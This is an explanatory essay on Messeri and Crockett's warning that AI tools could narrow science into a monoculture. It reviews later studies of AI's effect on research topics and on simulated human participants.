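# Messeri and Crockett's warning that AI could turn science into a monoculture

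## Two views of AI in science: a cure for human limits or a cause of monoculture

In a scientific monoculture, one approach to producing knowledge spreads at the expense of the alternatives. The term comes from farming, where a monoculture is a field planted with a single crop. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, published in *Nature* in March 2024, Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett argued that widespread use of artificial intelligence could create a scientific monoculture, and that scientists might then "produce more but understand less". Messeri is an anthropologist of science and technology at Yale University, and Crockett is a cognitive scientist at Princeton University. A *Nature* editorial, *Why scientists trust AI too much* (2024), took up their warning.

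Messeri and Crockett were arguing against the more hopeful view that AI can overcome the human limits holding science back. Researchers run short of time, money and attention, and they tend to favour their own hypotheses. Messeri and Crockett accept that these limits are real, but they doubt that scientists can hand the work to AI without losing something that researchers, despite their limits, had collectively supplied.

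### Where the argument came from

Two claims about AI prompted the article. One was that machine learning, software that learns patterns from examples, could predict which scientific findings would replicate, or hold up when other researchers repeated the study. Wu Youyou, Yang Yang and Brian Uzzi trained a model on the text of 388 psychology studies that other teams had tried to replicate, then used it to score more than 14,000 psychology papers. Crockett, Messeri and three colleagues objected in a letter, *The limitations of machine learning models for predicting scientific replicability* (2023). Two of the co-signers explained the objections in AI Snake Oil's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability*. They argued that the training sample was tiny, that the 14,000 papers came from journals and subfields very different from those in the sample, and that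 authors could learn to write in whatever style earned a good score.

Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023), in *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, re-examined the model and found duplicate papers in its training data. They also found that its predictions tracked language style, which does not make a finding replicate. Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023), in *Reply to Crockett et al. and Mottelson and Kontogiorgos*, defended the value of machine learning for replication research, but the writers at AI Snake Oil complained that the reply did not address their points.

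The other claim was that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could replace human participants in research. In the Scientific American interview *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, Messeri recalled that this was when she and Crockett "really started to think we needed to write something".

For their article, Messeri and Crockett read recent publications from across the sciences on how AI might improve research, and sorted the hopes they found into four roles. (3M Inside Angle, a company blog, puts the reading at more than 100 papers.) They say the list is not exhaustive, and that they kept the hopes most relevant to the risks they wanted to discuss. They predict a monoculture based on what scientists were proposing and on findings from psychology and studies of how research teams work. They ran no experiment and did not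 measure whether science had narrowed.

### What the optimists hope for

Messeri and Crockett named the four roles Oracle, Surrogate, Quant and Arbiter, one for each stage of a research project. Each role responds to a complaint most scientists would recognise.

The Oracle's role is to read the scientific literature. Scientists publish far more than anyone can follow, and advocates describe a literature "threatening to exceed the cognitive limits of human processing capacities". During the covid-19 pandemic, for instance, developers built AI tools to sort the flood of coronavirus papers. Advocates expect an Oracle to search more completely than a person and to summarise more fairly, since it has no favourite hypothesis to cherry-pick evidence for. Some also hope that it will propose hypotheses by connecting findings that no single reader has put together.

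The Surrogate supplies data that would be slow, costly or impractical to collect. Scientific American describes how computer scientists ran ChatGPT through the Milgram experiment. In the original, begun in 1961, an authority figure told people to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks. Seventy-five percent of the simulated participants gave shocks of 300 volts or more, close to how humans had behaved. Enthusiasts point out that such participants do not tire, need few incentives and could in principle stand for a very wide range of people. Researchers outside the human sciences have also used AI as a Surrogate, to generate artificial medical images and simulate the large-scale structure of the universe.

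The Quant analyses datasets that are too large for people to label by hand or too intricate for established statistics. Biologists already use AI to annotate protein functions and cell types. The more ambitious hope is that a Quant will find patterns that predict well but that no human could have found.

The Arbiter's role is to judge research. Editors receive more manuscripts than reviewers can handle, and reviewers have historically favoured certain scholars and institutions. Checking results by hand is even slower. According to the University of Notre Dame's *machine learning model has the potential to scale up replication research*, a single replication in psychology can take an average of 300 days. The model that scored 14,000 papers was an Arbiter, and this delay explains why its makers wanted one. However, *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* describes three AI systems,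 with quite different designs, that predicted experts' judgments of replicability with modest success but failed to separate the claims that replicated from those that did not. Their designers had only a limited set of replication outcomes, so the failure is stronger evidence against those systems than against using AI as an Arbiter at all.

Using AI in one role creates demand for the next. A Surrogate can produce more data than a laboratory could analyse by hand, so the laboratory needs a Quant. With both, it writes more papers. Journals then have more reason to use an Arbiter for reviewing, and scientists to use an Oracle for reading. An Oracle lets scientists plan their next study sooner, and the cycle starts again. Messeri and Crockett call the potential benefits "worth taking seriously", but the cycle could also make a field dependent on all four roles without anyone having decided that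 it should be.

### From trust to monoculture

No scientist can check everything, so each relies on colleagues for most of what he or she knows and has to decide whom to trust. Messeri and Crockett argue that scientists are likely to trust AI tools too easily. In the experiments they cite, people trusted AI more when a task seemed objective, when it called for deliberation rather than intuition, when human bias would do harm, and when the workload was heavy or the problem hard. Scientific research fits all these conditions. Advocates add to this trust by describing the tools as partners with superhuman abilities. The tools' output is also simple, broad and quantitative, qualities that people find satisfying in an explanation whether or not it is any good. Most of this work concerned trust in AI in general, so Messeri and Crockett are inferring, plausibly, that it applies to scientists.

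AI tools then spread because universities and journals reward output, so scientists have reason to adopt a tool that they trust and that saves them time. When Messeri and Crockett wrote, papers that used AI already drew more citations than others. As the tools spread, scientists use slower methods less, even if nobody has shown those methods to be worse. In *Doing more but learning less*, a Yale news release by Cummings (2024), Crockett said that if Surrogates seem to imitate survey answers accurately, experiments that require face-to-face meetings or measurements of physical behaviour could fall out of favour because they take longer and cost more.

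Messeri and Crockett expect the crowding-out to take two forms. In a monoculture of knowing, one way of asking questions and judging answers dominates, and they expect it to be the quantitative, predictive approach that suits AI. In a monoculture of knowers, the viewpoint built into AI tools dominates among those who produce knowledge.

Messeri and Crockett think that scientists may not notice the problem and correct course, because the same tools can leave them feeling that they understand more. One version of this is what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works more deeply than they do. Messeri and Crockett cite a 2016 study by Sloman and Rabb, in which online participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well reported understanding it better themselves, although nothing they had learned gave them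 any basis for this. They had mistaken other people's knowledge for their own. Machines can produce the same confusion. People who search the internet for explanations overrate what they know, and so do students who answer test questions with AI assistance.

A scientist under this illusion might train a Quant that predicts some phenomenon with 97 percent accuracy and conclude that she now understands it. Yet an accurate model can bear little relation to the process that generated the data. If she is working outside her own specialty, she is also less likely to notice when a result is too good to be true. A whole field can make a similar mistake. Its members may assume that the hypotheses AI can test are all the testable ones (the illusion of exploratory breadth), or that their tools have no viewpoint or represent every viewpoint (the illusion of objectivity).

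This step has the least support. The cited experiments tested online participants and students, who have less practice than scientists in doubting their own explanations, though Messeri and Crockett also cite work suggesting that scientists overrate the depth of their understanding. AI is commonly used to write papers, but according to The Transmitter's *betting blind on ai and the scientific mind*, neither enthusiasts nor critics have direct evidence of how this affects working scientists' understanding. The article adds that studies of this effect would be nearly impossible to run well.

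### The farming analogy and the corn blight of 1970

Farmers plant monocultures because they are efficient, but a pest or disease that can attack one plant can attack them all. Messeri and Crockett compare science to such farming to explain why narrowing it would do damage even if every AI tool worked as its makers intended. They do not give a particular harvest as an example, but a well-documented one shows how this happens.

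To produce hybrid corn, seed companies have to stop some plants from pollinating themselves, and for a long time they paid workers to pull off the pollen-bearing tassels by hand. In the early 1960s they began to make wide use of a trait called Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, which made this work unnecessary by leaving the plant without working pollen. By 1970 an estimated 85 to 90 percent of American corn carried the trait, according to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*, a Purdue University account. When breeders introduced it, nobody knew that it also made corn unusually vulnerable to a new race of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight, until then a minor disease in the United States. In 1970 the new race spread from the southeastern states as far as Minnesota and Ontario. Together with drought in some areas, it cut the harvest by about 700 million bushels, or roughly 15 percent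 of the 4.8 billion forecast, and some fields were almost a total loss. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) puts the cost at a billion dollars at the time.

The story matches Messeri and Crockett's argument fairly closely. The national corn crop stands for a field's research, and the seed companies that saved on labour stand for laboratories that adopt AI to save time. The shared trait is a method or model that most of those laboratories rely on, and its hidden susceptibility is a flaw in that model that nobody has yet recognised. The fungus is whatever exposes the flaw, such as a new kind of data on which the model goes wrong. The lost bushels are the false conclusions that follow in many places at once. Crockett described this last step to Scientific American in terms of foundation models, large AI systems that developers use to build tools for many different purposes. An error in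 one can surface in every field that uses it.

Historians disagree about what to blame for the blight. Bruns attributes it to relying too heavily on one type of seed. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, a reappraisal in the journal *Phytopathology*, rejects the idea of a grievous error and calls the epidemic an unlucky consequence of an advance that made seed production more efficient. The second reading arguably fits Messeri and Crockett's warning better, since a field as a whole can end up exposed even when each laboratory makes a sensible choice.

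The reappraisal also stresses that the epidemic lasted a single year, which supports their argument less well. Bauer reports record yields in 1971. He attributes them mostly to cool, dry weather and partly to farmers, who planted more of the resistant seed than anyone had expected and could do so because the older type of corn still existed. A research field that keeps its other methods in use has the same kind of reserve, but one that has stopped training people in them could not recover in a season. The damage would also be harder to detect, because a mistaken result looks much like a sound one and a discovery that nobody made leaves no trace, whereas any farmer can see the brown lesions that blight leaves.

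The epidemic changed how people thought about uniformity. According to the National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993), it alarmed scientists into preparing a 1972 national report on the genetic vulnerability of major crops. Messeri and Crockett want a similar discussion about AI to happen before a failure, because they think the risks will be much harder to address once AI is deeply embedded in research.

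### Why the authors do not expect better models to solve the problem

"We're not arguing that scientists shouldn't use AI tools," Messeri told Cummings, and Crockett has used machine learning in her own research for years. Their article lists uses they consider low-risk, such as drafting emails or generating code that the scientist could have written unaided given enough time. They also grant that any new technique can create a monoculture when scientists rush to exploit it, and that the tension between prediction and explanation predates recent AI.

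Messeri and Crockett give two reasons for thinking AI is a greater risk than earlier tools. First, its advocates foresee uses in nearly every discipline and at every stage of research, so a narrowing of science would not be limited to one field. Second, scientists may treat AI as a superhuman colleague rather than as equipment like a microscope or a statistics package, and people question their instruments more than they question a colleague they think is wiser than they are.

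Much of the public discussion of AI's faults concerns errors, especially hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. Messeri and Crockett hold that the risks they describe would remain even if engineers fixed these errors, because the risks arise from how scientists extend trust, choose questions and interpret results. More convincing tools could make the risks worse, since scientists may trust them more. Skilled use doesn't remove the risks either, because the productivity that skilled users gain helps AI-led research spread.

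The argument is stronger about misplaced trust in AI than about a narrowing of research. A flawless Oracle might well leave its users overconfident. But a monoculture of knowing depends on AI suiting some questions and not others, and that can change as the technology does. Messeri and Crockett wrote when GPT-4 was a leading model, and newer models have since been tested. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Older models produced a narrow cluster of similar ideas, while reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, produced a wider range. Technical progress had eased this kind of narrowness, but another remained, as no model, old or new, proposed a null hypothesis (the idea that an effect or a relationship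 does not exist) without being asked. The human scientists did so more freely. Two common technical remedies, giving a model access to the literature and telling it to adopt the persona of a scientist, brought only marginal gains. Further training on the scientists' ratings improved a model's ability to judge ideas much more, bringing it close to the consistency of human peer reviewers.

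## Does AI narrow the questions and methods of science?

The available methods affect the questions scientists ask. When one method is cheaper, faster or more prestigious, more researchers use it, and the field focuses more on the questions it can answer. Messeri and Crockett give online studies as a precedent. As these became popular in social science, researchers relied more on self-reports of behaviour and less on direct observation. This happened because questionnaires are easy to put online, and it didn't require anyone to decide that observation mattered less.

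In a monoculture of knowing, science as a whole would shift towards the questions and methods that suit AI. AI is good at turning complicated material, such as human language, into numbers. Researchers can pool numbers and compare them across settings, which they need to do to draw general conclusions. But two patients may give their care the same low score for different reasons, one because he is angry about the cost and the other because she felt ignored, and an interviewer would have learned the difference. Messeri and Crockett expect questions that depend on such details to get less attention. They think the human sciences are especially vulnerable, because these questions are common there and so are proposals to replace participants with AI.

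AI tools also contain decisions that their later users cannot see. Suppose a team builds a model to estimate people's political ideology from their writing. The team has to choose the training texts, decide who labels them and settle whether ideology is a single scale from left to right. Building such a tool takes dozens or even hundreds of these judgements, and another team could start from the same data and reach different conclusions. If the model leads to a prominent paper, teams without the resources to build their own will adopt it, and they will see only its scores. They may come to regard it as the only way to measure ideology, and then nobody will develop the rival measure that would have exposed its mistakes.

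The last part of the argument is that AI makes it easier to put accurate prediction ahead of causal explanation, as some scientists want to do. If nobody can explain why a model predicts well, scientists have little to build a theory from and little guidance when the model fails. If a field combines results from many such models, its scientists may struggle to notice errors or trace them to their source.

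Scientists could miss this narrowing if they mistake the hypotheses AI can test for all testable hypotheses, an error Messeri and Crockett call the illusion of exploratory breadth. Narrowing is also hard to notice in a field that publishes more findings every year. Messeri and Crockett inferred the danger from experience with earlier methods. If they are right, research that uses AI should concentrate on fewer topics, which others can check.

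### Evidence from 41 million papers

In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, Hao, Xu and colleagues reported that AI narrows the focus of science. They analysed 41.3 million papers from OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work. The papers were published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology.

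They trained a language model called BERT to tell from a paper's title and abstract whether it used AI. They trained it first on papers from eight AI journals and conferences, then on a wider set of publications that the first round had identified as mostly about AI. Experts labelled a sample of papers from each discipline, three to a paper, without seeing the model's answers. Measured against the experts' majority view, the model had an F1 score of 0.875, on a scale from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed papers and false alarms. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75 percent of the total.

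Hao and colleagues then measured how wide a range of subjects a group of papers covers. They used a second language model to convert each title and abstract into 768 numbers, which work like coordinates on a map where papers on similar subjects lie close together. From each discipline they randomly drew 1,000 papers that used AI, calculated their average position, and measured the distance from there to the farthest paper. This distance is the "knowledge extent". They did the same for 1,000 papers that did not use AI, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times.

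The median extent was 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers, and it was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of the 200-plus subfields. Extent depends only on the farthest paper in each sample, so a few outliers could distort it. But AI papers also had lower entropy, a measure of how evenly papers spread across the map, so outliers alone don't explain the concentration.

Hao and colleagues also looked at pairs of papers that cite the same earlier study and measured how often one paper in the pair cites the other. This "follow-on engagement" was 22 percent lower among papers citing AI work. Researchers in an emerging field usually respond to one another as well as to the work that started it. Around AI papers, they more often cited the original but not each other, and some who were unaware of each other's work wrote papers so close in subject that they probably overlapped.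 Yet the papers citing a given AI paper covered, on average, 3.46 percent more ground than those citing a non-AI paper, so the narrowing does not come from individual AI papers leading to narrower work.

The likelier reason is the amount of available data, which seemed to matter a good deal to how much AI research a topic attracted. A topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding had almost no relation to how much it attracted. There tends to be little data on questions about the origins of natural phenomena, so Hao and colleagues worry that scientists will neglect them.

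Individual scientists still have good reason to work on topics with plentiful data. Those who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior researchers who used it became project leaders after an average of 7.33 years, compared with 8.70 for those who did not. The productivity and citation advantages remained in comparisons of scientists with similar early careers, though this cannot rule out that more ambitious or better-funded people took up AI first.

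### What the comparison can support

Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied" by 4.63 percent. Their measurements support only the weaker claim that AI papers cover less ground than an equal number of other papers. Any method suits some subjects better than others, and papers that rely on electron microscopes would probably cluster too. AI papers make up less than one percent of the total, so other scientists could have kept studying exactly what they studied before. Showing that a monoculture is forming would require evidence that scientists abandoned other topics or methods as they took up AI. The coordinates may also exaggerate the clustering a little, since abstracts that share phrases such as "neural network" can look alike even when their subjects differ.

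Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish causation and that they miss uses of AI that researchers don't mention in their papers. Much of the AI they counted is very different from a chatbot. The most common methods include support vector machines, an older technique for sorting data into categories, and principal component analysis, a long-established way of summarising data. Their results for the period since ChatGPT's release follow the same pattern, but they call that part of the analysis preliminary.

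The study also excluded psychology, sociology and the other human sciences, where Messeri and Crockett expect some of the worst damage. It therefore gives their argument moderate support in fields where the argument was never strongest. The career figures arguably support it more than the 4.63 percent figure does, because they show why a small share of papers might grow.

### AlphaFold and the neglected proteins

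If researchers choose subjects that have available data, an AI tool that supplies data on neglected subjects should broaden the range of research. AlphaFold2, a system from Google DeepMind, offers a test of this. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from the sequence of its building blocks. Determining a structure in the laboratory can take months or years. In July 2021, biologists suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of predicted structures.

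Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared research on two groups of proteins before and after AlphaFold's release. Only 8 percent of the about 570,000 proteins in a curated database already had a structure from experiments, so AlphaFold added little for these. The rest went from no structure to a good prediction. After the release, basic research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to the others. The new papers on those proteins were also much more likely to cite AlphaFold, which suggests that the tool caused the increase. Hill and Stein saw no similar shift in early-stage drug research over three years, although those results are noisy.

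This is stronger causal evidence than anything in Hao and colleagues, because the same proteins appear before and after a sudden change. However, it covers only one tool in one area of biology, and another study in that area found a shift in the opposite direction. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) examined protein structures that laboratories determine by experiment and deposit in a public archive. It compared proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold could predict with high confidence. For a protein predicted entirely with high confidence, total deposits rose by 41 percent, and follow-up deposits on proteins that already had a structure rose by 64 percent. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and the newly solved proteins were more often close relatives of ones already solved. Laboratories produced more structures showing how a protein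 moves or binds to other molecules, and fewer from new protein families.

Both results can be right, because they concern different people. Hill and Stein counted papers by biologists who use structures, and a prediction lets these biologists start work on a protein they would have avoided. Mohnen and Gans counted the output of the specialists who produce structures. A good prediction gives these specialists less reason to solve a protein for the first time, and makes more detailed experiments cheaper. The first effect is harmful in the longer term, because later AI systems will learn from the structures that laboratories deposit now. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, tracked 245,396 structures in the same archive and reached the more hopeful conclusion that a long decline in the study of novel proteins halted after AlphaFold2. That can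 be true even if AlphaFold2 did not raise the number of first structures.

### Reading more widely

Language models might also broaden research by helping scientists find work they would otherwise miss. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They classed an author as a user once the wording of an abstract looked machine-assisted, and compared the works the author cited before and after that point with those cited by similar non-users. Users became 11.9 percent more likely to cite books. The works they cited were about four and a half months newer and had slightly fewer citations.

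Reading habits changed in the same direction. After Microsoft added GPT-4 to its Bing search engine in February 2023, people who reached preprints through Bing opened books at a 26.3 percent higher rate compared with people who came through Google. This is fairly good evidence that early language models did not send everyone to the same famous papers, as critics had feared an AI Oracle would. Kusumegi and colleagues caution that they cannot establish cause, and their data end before reasoning models and AI tools that carry out long literature searches arrived.

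Citing widely is different from asking varied questions, though. A hundred teams could cite a hundred different books while running much the same experiment. The measures here covered the format, age and popularity of the cited works, not the subject of the citing paper. A scientist with an AI research assistant may well read more broadly than before and still choose a project because the available data make it easy.

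### Why the studies of 2026 disagree

Later studies measured the variety of research more directly, and their results seem at first to contradict one another. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) asked in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* whether topic diversity changed after language models became widely available in late 2022. They used the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 to profile each paper by how often it used various scientific terms. For each year, they calculated the average distance between random pairs of papers, from 0 for identical profiles to 1 for no terms in common.

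Diversity barely changed in mathematics and physics. Computer science had been narrowing steadily since 2015 as researchers converged on deep learning and generative AI, but it did so slightly more slowly after 2022. In the health and life sciences, most of an apparent sharp fall in diversity after 2022 disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 boilerplate phrases, and the remaining change in trend was not statistically significant. Journals had begun to require standard statements about licensing, data and authors' contributions, which made papers on unrelated subjects look alike.

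*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) compared AI research with other research, as Hao and colleagues had done, and found that AI research was more concentrated on a few topics. The study covered 46 fields, including the social sciences and humanities, and used a language model to separate works that applied AI from works that only discussed it. In most fields, the share of works on the field's five most common topics was about 20 percentage points higher among works that used AI. The gap was smaller in a handful of fields, including education, but always in the same direction. This extends the finding of concentration to the social sciences and humanities but, like the earlier work, does not show that AI drew anyone away from other topics.

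By contrast, Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, compared about 700,000 AI papers with 430,000 others and found the AI papers more novel on two measures. The first was whether a paper cites journals and conference proceedings that are rarely cited together. After adjusting for field, year and other differences, AI papers were 16.1 percentage points more likely to reach the top tenth on this measure. Their advantage was only 5.0 points on the second measure, whether a paper introduces a phrase that later papers reuse. Ding and colleagues concede that the first result may be partly, perhaps largely, mechanical, because someone who applies image-recognition software to cells has to cite both computer science and biology, whether or not the idea is original. Papers that used an existing AI model as a tool scored highest on unusual citations and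 lowest on new phrases, while those that adapted a model to a scientific problem introduced new phrases more often.

The results of Ding and colleagues are compatible with those of Castro-Torres and colleagues, because each paper in a collection can be novel even if the collection as a whole lacks diversity. If a thousand teams apply the same kind of image classifier to a thousand sets of medical scans, each paper may combine literatures that are rarely brought together, yet all of the papers address the same kind of question.

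Bekkerman and colleagues found flat trends for a different reason. They averaged over all papers, whether or not the authors had used AI, and compared random pairs, which is an insensitive way to detect crowding. If a tenth of all papers moved into a single topic, only one random pair in a hundred would consist of two papers from that topic. The study also had only three years of data after 2022. Its results make a sudden, general collapse of variety unlikely, but a gradual concentration among AI users could continue for some time before it appeared in such averages.

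The evidence on methods is thinner. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that between a third and a half of AI works also reported using linear models, the standard statistical tools of quantitative research, compared with about a quarter of works using other methods. Researchers seem to use AI alongside conventional statistics rather than as a replacement for it. None of these studies measured whether interviews, fieldwork or other qualitative methods had declined, the loss that Messeri and Crockett describe most fully.

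### The questions that suit AI have changed

Most of this evidence concerns the use of AI to analyse data. Hao and colleagues concluded that the uses they could identify were mainly data processing and pattern recognition, which explains why so much of the work was on data-rich topics. Since 2024, AI systems have become much better at writing mathematical proofs and software. These tasks don't require a large dataset on the subject, and a computer can check a formal proof or run tests on a program. The older studies could hardly have detected this change. Hao and colleagues excluded mathematics and computer science, and in the data of Castro-Torres and colleagues, which end in 2024, mathematics stood out as the field where the use of AI was not growing exponentially.

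The range of questions AI can test has therefore changed, and scientists who choose questions to suit the tools will probably change theirs too. A theorist with a precise conjecture and no data had little use for a Quant in 2024 but may now get a great deal of help from AI. An anthropologist who wants to know why a community distrusts its hospital has neither a large dataset nor a proof to check, so neither kind of AI suits her question well.

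## Can AI stand in for many human viewpoints?

An anthropologist who grew up in a community and heard her neighbours' stories may think to ask why it distrusts its hospital. A standpoint like hers comes from a person's social position, training or experience and can help them see what others miss. Messeri and Crockett argue that standpoints influence which questions scientists choose, how they ask them and what they accept as an answer. If AI tools take over work that many different people used to do, science could become a monoculture of knowers, dominated by the viewpoint built into the tools.

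### Standpoint and objectivity

According to Messeri and Crockett, science has been a monoculture before. Scientists used to come from similar backgrounds, and they mistook their shared views for a neutral "view from nowhere". The mistake became visible only after people from other backgrounds joined the profession. Messeri and Crockett cite scholarship on this history but do not discuss a specific case in detail.

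Scholars then began to distinguish weak objectivity from strong objectivity. Weak objectivity ignores standpoints, assuming that a sound method removes the influence of the person who applies it. Under strong objectivity, researchers consider how their own standpoint might bias them and seek out people with other standpoints, who may question what everyone else takes for granted. Messeri and Crockett compare this to peer review, in which several people assess a finding instead of one.

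Messeri and Crockett cite research on the benefits of diverse teams. Groups whose members think differently solve problems better, especially complex ones, and produce better patents. Teams with more ethnic and gender diversity publish papers that attract more citations. The topics scientists study also correlate with their race and gender, which suggests that a more diverse profession covers more subjects.

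The findings on patents, citations and topics are correlational. Scientists largely choose their own collaborators, so a well-funded laboratory might attract both a varied staff and many citations without the variety causing the citations. Citations are also an awkward measure because, according to Messeri and Crockett, scholars from minority groups tend to do more innovative work, but fewer colleagues take it up. All of this research concerns human teams. It supports the warning about AI only where a tool replaces people with different viewpoints, since a tool that helps a varied team leaves the variety in place.

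An AI tool has a standpoint, which comes from its training data and its developers. Scientists who overlook this are under the illusion of objectivity. They may believe that an Oracle, which summarises the literature, or an Arbiter, which judges papers, has no standpoint. But an Arbiter trained on past reviewers' verdicts would learn their prejudices along with their expertise and apply both to every manuscript. Scientists may also believe that a Surrogate, which simulates research participants, can represent every standpoint. These two beliefs contradict each other, but a scientist who holds either one has little reason to consult more people.

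### The case for simulated participants

In 2023, several groups of social scientists proposed that language models could simulate human participants. Dillion and colleagues based their proposal on a correlation between people's moral judgments and GPT-3.5's, according to *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*. They conceded that models might represent some populations poorly and advised using simulated participants only for certain topics, tasks, samples and stages of research. Grossmann and colleagues were more ambitious, and thought that a properly trained model could represent "a vast array of human experiences and perspectives" and portray human behaviour more accurately than conventional methods.

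The hope that AI can stand in for many human viewpoints is more reasonable than it may sound, because conventional methods represent those viewpoints poorly. Psychologists have drawn most of their participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) countries. Recruiting more widely is expensive. Researchers in one study mentioned in Nautilus' *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives?* (2026) spent $2,125 on simulated participants for exploratory research that would have cost an estimated $375,000 with people.

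Early models were poor substitutes for a range of human viewpoints. *Using large language models to facilitate academic work in the psychological sciences* describes a "correct answer" effect, in which a model asked repeatedly about politics, economics or moral philosophy always or almost always gave the same answer. Crockett and Messeri also objected that the training data overrepresent people who are young, hold dominant views and express them in public, as well as people from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) countries.

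The best evidence for simulated participants is Centaur, a model of human choices published in *Nature* in July 2025. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They took Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, and trained it further on data from 160 psychology experiments, covering 60,092 participants and more than ten million choices. They held back a tenth of the participants and tested how well Centaur predicted those participants' behaviour. It did better than specialised models from cognitive science in all but one experiment. The scores imply that Centaur typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 64 percent, compared with 57 percent for the specialised models. It also predicted choices in kinds of experiment that were missing from its training, such as tests of logical reasoning.

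Binz and colleagues also used a game called the two-step task to check whether Centaur could reproduce differences between people. Some players repeat choices that have just been rewarded, others plan ahead using what they know of the game's structure, and others mix the two. When Centaur played by itself, its simulated players showed the same spread of strategies. A model that had learned only how the average person behaves could not have done this.

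But people who share a strategy in a game can have very different standpoints. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their data have a strong WEIRD bias and leave out individual details such as age, personality and socioeconomic status. Centaur therefore had little data from which to learn how a person's place in society affects their choices. It can also miss differences in meaning between similarly worded statements. Nautilus reports that Centaur rated cutting off a local elder's beard to shame him as morally equivalent to cutting it off to shave him.

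### How well models speak for social groups

In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested whether models can represent particular groups. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. Wang and colleagues then told four language models to answer from the perspective of each identity, and collected 100 answers per question. This let them check whether a model sounded more like members of the group or outsiders imitating them.

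Wang and colleagues compared the answers in six ways for each model. When they asked what it is like to be a member of the group in America, this gave 24 comparisons. Models speaking as a White person were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of them, compared with 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, models were significantly closer to the imitations in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision and 26 for women, but only 15 for White people. They found no such pattern in narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive, where people's identities made little difference to their answers.

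They attribute the outsider's voice to the training data. Online text rarely identifies its author's social group, and text that mentions a group may well come from someone outside it. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about being unable to fully see "the images of crowds at the border". A person with impaired vision has little reason to mention their eyesight when giving an opinion on immigration.

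All four models also made each group look more uniform than it was, giving less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. When Wang and colleagues sorted the answers into five categories, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of them in 100 attempts. When answering as non-binary people, the models often produced complaints about others ignoring their pronouns, while the human participants described more complicated situations, such as using both "he" and "they".

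Two technical remedies helped only partly. Giving the model a name such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man", often brought its answers closer to those of Black participants. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, turned the answers into nonsense before they became as varied as people's. Wang and colleagues still allow some uses, such as pilot studies or research that would expose participants to distressing material.

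Wang and colleagues ran their tests in mid-2023, on models that are now several generations old. They expect the faults to persist as long as developers train models to predict online text, because this training favours the most likely answer. The argument is convincing as an explanation of why models portray groups as an outsider would, but weaker as an explanation of why their answers are so uniform. A model does best at this training when its probabilities match the real spread of answers, and Binz and colleagues used the same kind of training for Centaur, which did reproduce a spread of strategies. The uniformity of the GPT models may come more from the later training that makes chatbots agreeable, as Wang and colleagues also suspect.

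Somewhat later models had similar problems. Researchers at Penn State questioned more than 1,500 personas generated by models including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and DeepSeek v2.5, and compared the answers with those of people from similar backgrounds. The personas used more of the stereotyped language often applied to minority groups.

### The later work of Messeri and Crockett

Messeri and Crockett returned to simulated participants in *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science* (*Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, 2025). They expect Surrogates to entrench the habits that already narrow cognitive science, while scientists come to believe their findings apply more widely than they do. Researchers have to check a Surrogate against human data, and according to Nautilus, most of the suitable data come from simple computer tasks. Messeri and Crockett see the gap between "the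 complicated human and the tamed laboratory subject" widening as experiments move from the laboratory to online platforms and then to Surrogates.

Using a Surrogate to represent a neglected group is somewhat circular. Scientists can't tell whether the Surrogate is accurate without studying the group, and once they have studied it, they need the Surrogate less. *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries*, a recent test of four models, supports this point. It found that the models simulated patients most reliably in groups whose members gave similar answers and least reliably in groups whose answers varied. Hospitals need to hear from those more varied groups to learn whether patients can follow their instructions.

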